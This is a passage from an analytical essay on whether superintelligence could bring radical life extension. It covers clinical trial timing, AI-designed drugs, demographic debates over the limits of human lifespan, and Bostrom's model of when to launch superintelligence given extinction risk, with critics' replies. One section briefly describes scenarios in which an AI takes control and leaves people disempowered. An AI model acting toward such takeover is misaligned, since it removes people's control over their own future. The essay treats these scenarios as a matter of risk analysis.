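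Suppose 6,000 people take part and 2% of the untreated half die each year. If 60 people die each year in the untreated half and 48 in the treated half, the trial needs nearly six years to record enough deaths. With ten times as many people, it would need about seven months.

| Cut in death rate | Deaths needed | With 6,000 people | With 60,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,830 | 25 years | 2.5 years |
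| 20% | 630 | 5.8 years | 7 months |
| 30% | 250 | 2.4 years | 3 months |
| 50% | 65 | 9 months | 4 weeks |

These times leave out recruitment. They are also based on a constant underlying death rate of 2%, but participants' death rate would rise as they aged, which would shorten the longest trials.

A real trial came out close to this. Novo Nordisk tested its weight-loss drug semaglutide on 17,604 overweight people with heart disease. After an average of 3.3 years, 833 had died, and the death rate was 19% lower among those who took the drug. The trial took almost five years, including recruitment.

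A larger trial helps only if the treatment works at once. For a drug that slows ageing, a longer trial is much more useful. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would be far better than anything that exists, but a 70-year-old who took it for a year would still age six months and, by the Gompertz law, have a death rate only about 4% lower than without it. The difference would take five years to reach 20%. To detect the drug's effect within one year, a trial would need about 70,000 deaths, and therefore about 3.5 million participants.

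Rejuvenation would be much easier to detect. If a treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, their yearly risk of death would fall from 5.2% to just under 1%. A trial of 500 people aged 80 would have about 15 deaths in a year, nearly all in the untreated half, which would usually be enough to show that the treatment works. This is the best argument for Amodei's view that trials will delay good drugs by only about a year. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports this view when the benefit is large and immediate.

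But a short trial can't reveal harms that take years to appear. In the Women's Health Initiative, American researchers gave hormones or a placebo to 16,608 women after menopause. Breast cancer rates were similar in both groups for about four years and then rose among the women taking hormones. A six-month trial with ten times as many women would have missed this. An 80-year-old might sensibly accept an unknown risk ten years away in return for a much lower risk of dying now, but this makes less sense for a healthy 30-year-old, who is already unlikely to die soon and has many more years of life to lose.

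### Ways to shorten the wait

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much time companies can save by working on several steps in parallel. Pfizer and BioNTech combined trial phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Their main trial began in July 2020 and produced its final result in November: 162 cases of the disease in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. US regulators authorized the vaccine three weeks after the companies applied.

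That speed depended on infections being common, the disease appearing within days and the vaccine working extremely well. The same approach would suit a powerful rejuvenation treatment, but not one that slows ageing gradually. The speed also required a lot of money and cooperation, and Deloitte finds that the industry lost its urgency once the emergency ended. Phase III trials took 12% longer in 2024 than the year before. Volunteers could also run short, since a hundred simultaneous trials of 60,000 people each would need six million.

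Trials can also measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner than the death rate. In the mid-1990s, regulators approved new HIV drugs because the drugs lowered the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to count deaths. The drugs turned out to save many lives.

Judging drugs by a measurement instead of by survival went badly wrong in the treatment of irregular heartbeats. People with irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. American researchers later found in a placebo-controlled trial that two of these drugs increased deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

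The leading surrogates for ageing are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. They predict deaths fairly well in large populations, but irregular heartbeats did too and still proved to be an unreliable surrogate. The clocks also gave different results in CALERIE, the calorie restriction trial, where one showed ageing slowing by 2–3% and two others showed no clear change.

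Researchers have studied the effect of fish oil on both aging clocks and deaths. In a Swiss analysis of 777 older people, three years of omega-3 supplements turned several clocks back by about three or four months. In an American trial of nearly 26,000 people over about five years, 493 people taking omega-3 died, compared with 485 taking a placebo. Being three months younger should lower a person's death rate by only about 2%, which is far too little for a trial of that size to detect, so the trial can't show whether the clocks are right about fish oil.

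To validate an ageing clock, researchers have to show that it would have predicted the effects of treatments known to change how long people live. They could start with stored blood from old trials in which investigators counted deaths. AI could help a lot with this work because those trials have already finished. But drugs like semaglutide may save lives by preventing heart disease without slowing ageing much, and no treatment is known to slow ageing in people. Researchers will probably need a long trial to show that the first treatment that does so works, after which a validated clock could make later trials much faster.

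Simulation would avoid the wait altogether if it were accurate enough. Kelly objects that a simulation runs faster than a body only by leaving things out, and that a complete one would run slower. The second claim is plausible but matters little, because a useful simulation doesn't have to be complete. Weather forecasts don't track individual air molecules, yet they can predict tomorrow's rain.

His better objection is that researchers have to check a simulation against real outcomes, and they can't speed those up. Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather every day, and have improved their models over thousands of such comparisons. But researchers can't fully check a simulation of a drug's effect on 70-year-olds over 20 years until 20 years have passed. They can check parts of it sooner, such as how the liver breaks down the drug, so simulation will probably replace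 some animal tests and early safety work long before it replaces trials of treatments for ageing.

Abolishing regulatory review would save only roughly an eighth of the time between a drug's first human trial and its approval, because review takes about 1.3 of those ten years or so. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began offering reviews of one to two months for selected drugs. Requiring fewer or shorter trials would save more time, but patients would then take drugs with less evidence behind them. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, though its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited. Early approval gave some patients access sooner but didn't speed up finding out whether the drug worked. Its maker abandoned it in 2024.

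### AI-designed drugs in people

AI-designed drugs have been in human trials since 2020. These are some of the best-known results:

| Drug | Developers | Condition | Furthest stage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib | Nimbus, Takeda | Psoriasis | Phase III | Succeeded in two trials (2025) |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Scarring of the lungs | Phase II | Lung capacity rose in a small trial (2025) |
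| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase II | Early signs of benefit faded; dropped (2025) |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase II | No better than placebo (2023) |
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia, Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | Dropped (2022) |

AI contributed to each drug to a different extent. Software that simulates the physics of molecules contributed a lot to zasocitinib, while REC-994 was an existing compound that Recursion's image analysis identified. Rentosertib is the clearest example of AI's contribution, because AI helped choose the target and design the molecule.

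The rentosertib trial included 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With groups that small, the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, then more than four years to publish Phase II results. AI shortened the early part of the process, but the rest took about as long as usual.

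Jayatunga and colleagues counted results for AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above Norstella's average of 47%. This suggests AI is already good at designing molecules that people can take safely, although companies may have chosen unusually safe targets. In Phase II, where a drug has to help patients, four of ten succeeded. Norstella's average is 28%, and with only ten drugs the true rate could easily be that low or twice as high. Most drugs fail in Phase II, so results from many more drugs there would be the best early sign of whether AI is improving the biology as well as the chemistry.

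### Trials aimed at ageing

Trials of drugs that target ageing have mostly disappointed. In 2019 the company resTORbio gave about a thousand people over 65 a drug related to rapamycin, hoping to strengthen their immune systems. An earlier trial had looked promising, but in this Phase III trial the drug didn't reduce respiratory illness. In a 2020 trial of 183 people with arthritic knees, injections of Unity Biotechnology's drug for killing senescent cells relieved pain no better than a placebo. A year-long trial of low-dose rapamycin in 114 healthy adults, published in 2025, found that the drug didn't reduce fat around the organs, which was the trial's main goal, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle.

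These trials tested a few drugs at particular doses for particular problems, so they don't show that the underlying idea is wrong. A drug might do little for a knee and still slow ageing elsewhere in the body. But none of the trials produced a success in humans that supporters of the claim that superintelligence will lead to immortality could build on.

The largest relevant trial tested a much simpler treatment, daily aspirin. Researchers in Australia and the United States gave aspirin or a placebo to 19,114 healthy older people to see whether aspirin would lengthen the time they lived without dementia or lasting disability. After nearly five years it hadn't, and the death rate was 14% higher in the aspirin group. Many doctors had expected a benefit because aspirin helps people who have already had a heart attack.

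Partial cell reprogramming is at a much earlier stage. For its optic nerve trial, Life Biosciences planned to use a harmless virus to carry three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye of each patient. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated, and doctors can examine it directly. The trial's main purpose is to test safety, though a tumour might take years to appear. Improved vision would be an important result, but it would provide little evidence about whether reprogramming can rejuvenate a heart or a brain.

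The best-known plan for testing a treatment for ageing itself is TAME, a trial of the cheap diabetes drug metformin. The American doctor Nir Barzilai and colleagues want to give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, and count how many die or develop a new disease of old age, such as cancer, heart disease or dementia. Counting diseases as well as deaths lets them use a smaller group. They discussed the design with the US regulator in 2015, but by 2025 they still hadn't raised enough money to begin.

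Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit much from a successful trial. A superintelligence could have designed TAME within hours, but the trial would still have needed funding. A six-year trial that starts in 2027 would produce results in 2033 at the earliest, a year after Kurzweil expects medicine to reach escape velocity.

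## Whether human lifespan has a limit

Faster trials would lead to much longer lives only if some treatment can extend life that much. Many demographers think average lifespan in the richest countries is already close to the longest that medicine can achieve without slowing ageing itself.

The best-known recent case for this view is *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Nature Aging, 2024), by S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and colleagues. They compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with the longest-lived populations: Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. They counted a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year as "radical". Rich countries usually gained that much in the twentieth century, and supporters of superintelligence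 expect far more.

Life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the period, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024). ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the gains shrank from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, with almost no gain in the United States. The physician Peter Attia notes in a summary of the study that only Hong Kong in the 1990s and South Korea in the 2010s reached the "radical" pace.

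### Why each extra year costs more

Gains in life expectancy have slowed mostly because people now lose fewer years of life when they die. If death rates fall by 1% at every age, life expectancy rises by about 1% of the average number of years lost per death. Around 1900, many of the dead were small children and the average loss was more than 20 years, so a fall of 4 or 5% in death rates added a year to life expectancy. Japanese women who die today lose about nine years on average, so adding a year requires a fall of about 11%.

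Olshansky and colleagues calculated that death rates at every age would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, which fits this rule. For women, they calculated that going from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% fall. That looks too high, since by the same rule a fall of that size would add about two years.

The cost of an extra year also stops rising eventually. Once nearly all deaths happen in old age, the Gompertz law fixes it at a fall of about 8% for each year gained. But every further 8% has to come out of a smaller number of remaining deaths. With the values for US men used earlier:

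| Years added to life expectancy | Fall in death rates at every age | Roughly equivalent to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 23% | Curing all cancer |
| 4 | 29% | Curing all heart disease |
| 9 | 53% | Curing both |
| 20 | 82% | |
| 31 | 93% | Raising American life expectancy from 79 to 110 |

Official estimates agree with the top two rows. The CDC's *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) implies that eliminating heart disease would add almost four years to life expectancy and eliminating cancer just over three. Cancer caused nearly a quarter of American deaths, but the gains are small because, as Comfort pointed out in 1970, people saved from one disease soon die of another. Olshansky compares this to Whac-a-Mole, with the moles coming up faster the longer people live.

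Curing both cancer and heart disease would add more years than the sum of the separate gains, because people saved from cancer would no longer be at risk from heart disease. This slightly strengthens the case that superintelligence could bring immortality, since a superintelligence might cure many diseases at once. But even preventing 93% of deaths at every age would raise the average lifespan only to 110, as would slowing ageing by about a third throughout life.

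Olshansky and colleagues claim that radical life extension is implausible this century unless someone learns to slow ageing. Olshansky (2024), in *From Life Span to Health Span*, calls the limit on life expectancy a "glass ceiling" that a technology for slowing ageing could break. The group's claim therefore doesn't directly contradict Bostrom or Amodei, who expect a superintelligence to find out how to slow ageing.

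### Living to 100 and beyond

At 2019 death rates, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in Hong Kong would reach 100, the highest shares in the study. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives 3.1% and 1.3% for the United States. These figures are based on death rates never improving again. In their forecast for this century, Olshansky and colleagues considered it optimistic to expect more than 15% of women and 5% of men in most countries to reach 100 without drugs that slow ageing.

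They then calculated that if Japanese women's life expectancy kept rising by 0.3 years annually for 75 years, it would reach about 110, with one woman in five living past 120 and 6% reaching 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find this ridiculous. These ages are far beyond anything yet seen, but the 6% figure depends on how the extra years are spread across the population. If every death came 22 years later, even Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, would not have reached 150.

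Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast slower gains in life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 than for earlier generations. They attribute more than half of the slowdown to death rates under age five, which had already fallen so low that further declines could add little. This supports the view that the twentieth century's gains can't be repeated, but it isn't evidence that 80-year-olds have reached a biological limit.

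### Limits that people have already passed

Experts have proposed limits to life expectancy that proved too low. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not rise above 64.75 years, unaware that women's life expectancy in New Zealand was already higher. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected such forecasts in 2002 and found that life expectancy passed each proposed limit an average of five years after its publication, as Pearce and Raftery (2021) recall in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*. Oeppen and Vaupel also documented the steady rise in the highest national life expectancy that Bostrom cites, about 2.5 years per decade.

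Gains in longevity can also resume after a pause. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) reports that many people in the 1960s thought medicine had little left to offer once it had nearly eliminated deaths from infections. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease and stroke then lengthened lives substantially. The paper finds that life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland, and suggests that progress against cancer and dementia could bring another such gain.

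But Olshansky's own limit has lasted much longer than Dublin's. In 1990 he and two colleagues wrote that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. More than 35 years later, Hong Kong has slightly exceeded that figure, and no large country has reached it. Extending the steady trend has given a less accurate forecast. Japanese women held the record in 2000, at 84.6 years, and another 2.5 years per decade would have brought the record to 90.6 in 2024. Japanese women's life expectancy that year was 87.1, and women in Hong Kong were only about a year ahead. The history of broken limits is a good reason to distrust any exact ceiling, but it no longer supports extending the old trend.

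### How old the oldest people can get

Demographers disagree about whether maximum lifespan has a ceiling. *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (Dong, Milholland and Vijg, 2016) examined the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States. That age rose by about 0.15 years annually from 1968 to 1994 and then stopped rising. The paper estimated that the yearly maximum had settled at around 115, and that the chance of anyone dying at over 125 in a given year was below one in 10,000.

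The evidence for a halt was weak. It rested on 12 yearly maximums after 1994, and the apparent decline in them was well within the range of chance (p = 0.27). Calment's death in 1997, near the start of that period, helped tilt the later trend downwards. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, found errors in the calculations, including a mistake with logarithms, and concluded that the limit is flexible and rising. Jan Vijg has told Scientific American that nobody ever found flaws in the data, but many of the objections concern how he and his colleagues analysed it.

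Other demographers ask whether the risk of death keeps rising in extreme old age. In *The Plateau of Human Mortality* (2018), Barbi, Lagona and colleagues followed 3,836 Italians who were 105 or older between 2009 and 2015. Officials had checked their ages with unusual care. For Italian women born in 1904, the risk of death rose about 10% with each year of age between 65 and 80. After 105 it was level, within the margin of error. Each year 47.5% of those still alive died, and the average time left was about a year and a half.

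If the risk of death stays level with age, no particular age is impossible, but extreme ages are still very unlikely. At the Italian rate, someone aged 105 has about one chance in 58,000 of reaching 122, and one in four trillion of reaching 150. *Comment on "The plateau of human mortality"* uses the same data to argue that lifespans can't go much beyond 122 unless medicine changes how fast people age.

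The plateau also does not show that ageing stops at 105. Frail people die sooner, so the survivors at each age are increasingly those who were robust to begin with. The group's average risk of death can therefore stay level even while every person in it continues to age.

The plateau might also come partly from mistakes in the records. So few people reach 105 that even a tiny share of younger people wrongly recorded as that old can make up a noticeable part of the group. Their lower death rates flatten the curve. Newman (2018), in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, showed that error rates below one in 10,000 could produce a false plateau. Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, defended the Italian study, replying that the way Italian towns registered births made the necessary errors implausible.

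Data from other countries don't settle the matter. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (2021) found no rapid rise in the risk of death after 105 in any population it covered. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (2019) cites an analysis in which the Gompertz law fitted death rates among very old people fairly well in Sweden and the Netherlands but badly in France and Italy. Newman has also questioned records of extreme age in general. According to *Red zones* (2025), he found that the number of Americans recorded as reaching 110 fell by 80% where states introduced birth certificates. Some researchers doubt Calment's age and suggest that her daughter took over her identity in the 1930s, though most specialists reject this.

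Pearce and Raftery turned the plateau into a forecast with dates and odds. They used 1,119 people from 13 countries who had lived to at least 110, and found that about half died in each following year. They then estimated how many more people will reach 110 this century:

| Greatest age reached by 2100 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Over 122 | More than 99% |
| At least 126 | 89% |
| At least 128 | 44% |
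| At least 130 | 13% |

These records could be broken just because more people reach 110, but they would rise slowly. At these death rates, doubling the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected record by only about 11 months. A typical record of 150 would require more than five trillion people to reach 110.

This forecast differs sharply from that of Dong and colleagues, whose odds imply less than a 1% chance that anyone will die at over 125 by 2100. Leaving out Calment makes little difference to Pearce and Raftery's results. Exame's *Até quantos anos o ser humano pode viver?* (2026) reported in October that nobody had beaten her record. According to Upworthy's *Science thought the human lifespan was 122 years*, the oldest living person in July was Ethel Caterham of Britain, at 116.

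### What animals show

Other species are the best evidence that human lifespan isn't fixed by a law of nature. Mice live about three years, while naked mole-rats, rodents of similar size, can live more than 30. Bowhead whales can live more than 200. *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy* (2026) notes that turtles and naked mole-rats show "negligible senescence", meaning that their risk of death hardly rises with age. Mammals can therefore evolve to age very slowly, although this takes millions of years and changes to a great many genes.

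Biologists have also lengthened animal lives in the laboratory. Silencing a single gene involved in insulin signalling can nearly double a worm's life, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* describes. The gains are usually smaller in more complex animals:

| Animal | Treatment | Gain in lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | Silencing one gene | About 100% |
| Roundworm | The strongest single mutation | Up to 900% |
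| Fruit fly | A mutation in the same signalling system | Up to 48% |
| Mouse | A mutation that also causes dwarfism | 50–70% |
| Mouse | Rapamycin from middle age | 9–14%, among the longest-lived |
| Rhesus monkey | Less food | A gain in one trial, none in another |
| Human | Any | None proven |

Part of the decline comes from comparing different treatments. Biologists can alter a worm's genes before it hatches, but a drug for people would have to work in adults who have already aged. A mutation that leaves a mouse tiny and infertile would also be useless as a medicine.

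The animals' biology probably explains much of the rest. Many of these treatments imitate famine. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair explains that some animals respond to hunger by putting less energy into growth and reproduction and more into maintaining their bodies, so that they can breed when food returns. A young worm can survive for months in a dormant form, several times its normal lifespan, and the gene that doubles its life helps control the switch into that form. People have no such form, and a famine of a few months is a small part of a human life, so there was less evolutionary pressure for a response that adds decades.

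Adult worms also have only about a thousand body cells, which no longer divide, so they don't get cancer. Mice and people have to replace cells without letting any grow out of control. People also live far longer than most mammals of their size, which suggests that human bodies already use some of the defences that treatments switch on in shorter-lived animals.

Mouse experiments may miss a problem in human brains. Caglayan, Lamba and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations and single-nucleus transcriptomics reveal uniquely human properties of neuronal aging*, counted mutations in the brain cells of six mammals. The cells gained mutations at similar yearly rates in every species, so human neurons end life with more than 12 times as many as mouse neurons. A drug could therefore rejuvenate a mouse completely without being tested against that much damage.

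Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) estimated how much somatic mutations limit lifespan in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*. In their model, people who don't age at all live for a median of 1,759 years. Adding mutations, but no other form of ageing, reduced the median to between 146 and 194 years. The liver could last thousands of years by replacing its cells, but the brain and heart, which replace very few, failed much sooner.

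This is an upper bound, as the title calls it, only if nobody can repair the mutations or replace the cells, which Drexler and de Grey hoped to do. Replacing neurons without losing memories would be extremely hard, so the model is more useful for showing where a cure would be most difficult than for setting a maximum age.

### The wager

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad told a reporter that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and on 15 September each put $150 into an investment fund, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*. They signed a contract that gives the money to the winner or his descendants.

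Austad wins if someone of sound mind has reached 150 by 1 January 2150, so that person must have been born by 1 January 2000. According to Newswise's *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*, three scientists will decide the result, using documents such as birth certificates if they can. The $500 million in the headline is what the fund might be worth by then, which would require returns of about 10% a year for 150 years. At 5%, it would be worth less than $500,000.

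CLP Magazine reported that Austad put his chances of winning the bet that someone would live to 150 at better than even, while Olshansky thought 130 was about the longest a human could live. A prediction market once put the probability of nearly the same event at 64%. The bet remains open, and nobody now alive is close to 150. If death rates in extreme old age stay as they are, Austad has essentially no chance, so the outcome depends on whether a new treatment arrives in time.

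Such a treatment would have to be powerful, but it wouldn't have to reach many people. If a million people aged 60 began a treatment in 2059 that halved their rate of ageing, about 45 of them would reach 150 in 2149, based on the values for US men. If it slowed ageing by only a quarter, practically none would. Austad could therefore win the bet without longevity escape velocity.

Olshansky told Newswise that the two men agree "on just about everything" except the record age, the subject of their bet. He also sees great promise in research on slowing ageing, but he wants it to aim for healthy years rather than long life.

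### Evidence from a world without treatments for ageing

The demographic evidence is strong where the future resembles the past. If medicine keeps treating one disease at a time, it will probably add years rather than decades to life expectancy, however quickly it improves. This weakens any forecast that reaches 150 years by extending the twentieth century's trend, as Amodei's partly does.

We can infer much less from these data about a treatment that slows or reverses ageing, because nobody in them had received one. Mair accepts the findings of Olshansky and colleagues but points out that no health system between 1990 and 2019 was trying to slow ageing, and that past data can't show whether the limit will hold. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, similarly argues that treatments that slow ageing raise the maximum lifespan of animals, and that doctors haven't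 yet used them in people. Even Dong and colleagues saw no scientific reason why efforts to slow ageing must fail.

Olshansky compares believers in unlimited lifespans to someone who sees the record for running a mile fall from 4 minutes 28 seconds to 3 minutes 43 and concludes that a person will one day run it in no time at all. The comparison is a good reply to people who extend trends, but it doesn't rule out a new technology. A motorcyclist can cover a mile in under 30 seconds, and nobody could have predicted from running records whether the motorcycle would be invented. People who forecast immortality through superintelligence need positive evidence that a treatment is possible, and the best evidence so far comes from animals.

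Future evidence could count against either side. If life expectancy in a country where people already live very long rose by three years per decade for 20 years, without any drug that slows ageing, Olshansky would be wrong about ordinary medicine. A verified death at 126 would seriously weaken the case for a fixed maximum near 115, though it would barely support the case for 150. The most important evidence would be a large trial in which the treated group's risk of death took 12 years to double instead of eight. Existing data would then no longer be a guide to how long people could live.

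Supporters should become less confident if treatments that double the lifespan of mice repeatedly do little for monkeys, or if combining several repairs in old animals works no better than the best one alone. A generation of people whose blood, skin and livers stayed young but whose brains still failed at about 100 would be stronger evidence against their view. A failure to slow ageing by 2040 would be weaker evidence if superintelligence had not arrived by then, because the combined forecast depends on what superintelligence could discover.

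## Whether people would live to receive the benefit

Even if some treatment can end ageing, superintelligence would help people only if it left them alive, worked for them and produced treatments that reached them before they died. Good assumed the machine would be docile, but Vinge thought it would not be.

These conditions can fail separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction from the permanent collapse of civilization and from disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any real influence. An AI that took control and had no interest in people might leave them to live ordinary lives and die of old age. Forecasts of extinction and of immortality would then both be wrong.

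### Bostrom's calculation

In his 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom weighs the chance that it gives people much longer lives against the chance that it kills everyone. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and considers only the interests of people already alive.

These people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation gives them his figure of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then raises average remaining lifespan if

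(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years, 60 replaces 1,400 and the limit falls to 33%.

The paper assumes the medical result rather than forecasting it. In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he had picked the number 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. In an interview in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK, he called 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". That range may be conservative for people who have stopped ageing, since medicine might also prevent many deaths from accidents and infections, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to stop ageing.

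### When rejuvenation is uncertain

Let p be the probability that a person who survives the launch gets rejuvenation, and suppose that everyone else keeps their 40 years. For p to be high, the biology has to work, the AI has to act for people, and the treatment has to arrive in time. Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should set p at about 12%. The highest risk at which launching still raises average lifespan is then

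1 − 40 / (1,400p + 40(1 − p))

| Chance of rejuvenation (p) | Limit if all years count equally | Limit with a 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

The middle column falls slowly because even a small chance of 1,400 years adds a lot to the average lifespan. But averages can be a poor guide here. With p at 10% and the risk at 77%, launching means a 77% chance of dying at once, a 21% chance of an ordinary lifespan and a 2% chance of a very long one. Many people would refuse that gamble even though it leaves their average lifespan unchanged.

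The right-hand column uses one of Bostrom's settings, in which each year of life counts about 3% less than the year before. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, so doubts about the medicine matter far more. Whether people should discount their own future at all is debatable, but without discounting, centuries that nobody has ever lived dominate the decision.

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median estimates of the risk of human extinction in surveys of AI researchers are often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on that scale. These estimates are far below 97% and mostly below 33%. But they are close to 7%, so for someone who discounts the future and gives rejuvenation a 10% chance, the decision depends on which researchers are right.

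### Waiting for safer systems

Bostrom's next model includes delay as an option alongside launching now or never. In each year of delay, 2.5% of the people waiting die, and safety research reduces the remaining risk by a fixed percentage.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait cuts it to 45%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%. That is a much bigger gain than the 2.5% of people lost, so waiting is worthwhile. The gains shrink as the risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

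(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly hazard before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the hazard afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk falls. This level depends on how fast safety research progresses, but not on how high the risk was at the start.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
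| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

In the top row, where safety research is very slow, launching superintelligence at a 69% risk of killing everyone maximizes average lifespan in the model, because most people now alive would otherwise die while waiting.

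Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

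The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean over 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. People do have about 40 years left on average, but their deaths are concentrated later in life than a constant death rate implies. If the rate stayed at 0.75%, the best wait in the 50% case above would be 20 years instead of 9.4. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait for them is somewhere between the two.

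It also varies greatly with age. These are the best waits for American men, using the Gompertz values from earlier sections in place of a constant hazard, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year:

| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 28 years | 3% |
| 40 | 19 years | 7% |
| 60 | 10 years | 17% |
| 80 | Under 3 years | 38% |

Bostrom also argues, without these numbers, that old or sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people. A launch date that suits an 80-year-old exposes a 20-year-old to more than ten times the risk the 20-year-old would choose.

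### The critics' case

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that wants what people want, would have an excellent chance of radically extending life. But he objects to basing the decision on the lifespans of people now alive, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Bostrom himself used to argue that a future in space could support more than 10²³ lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that this argument was about losing all intelligent life, as in an asteroid strike, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. That reassures only people who would value a future with AI and no humans.

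When a Wired interviewer raised future births, Bostrom said he had been very concerned with them, but that in this paper he was considering what would be best for the people who exist now, as quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. On LessWrong he added that he would not argue that this focus is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of a more plausible one.

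Häggström considers this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. It is normal for philosophers to work out what follows from a moral view, but the paper's abstract opens by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery without making the claim conditional on such a view. Unlike developing superintelligence, surgery risks only one patient's life, and that patient has usually agreed to it.

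Many living people also care about what happens after they die. In the discussion under Bostrom's post, one reader reran his model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. So Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on people caring almost nothing about the distant future.

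It is unclear how much they do care. Another commenter cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but most did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Bostrom thinks family ties roughly cancel out, since love for one's children is a reason to wait and love for one's parents is a reason to hurry. His argument works for living relatives but leaves out great-grandchildren.

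Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that the trade-offs are worth analysing regardless of who should make the decision. This is true, but consent matters because, as the table of ages shows, people would be imposing very different risks on one another.

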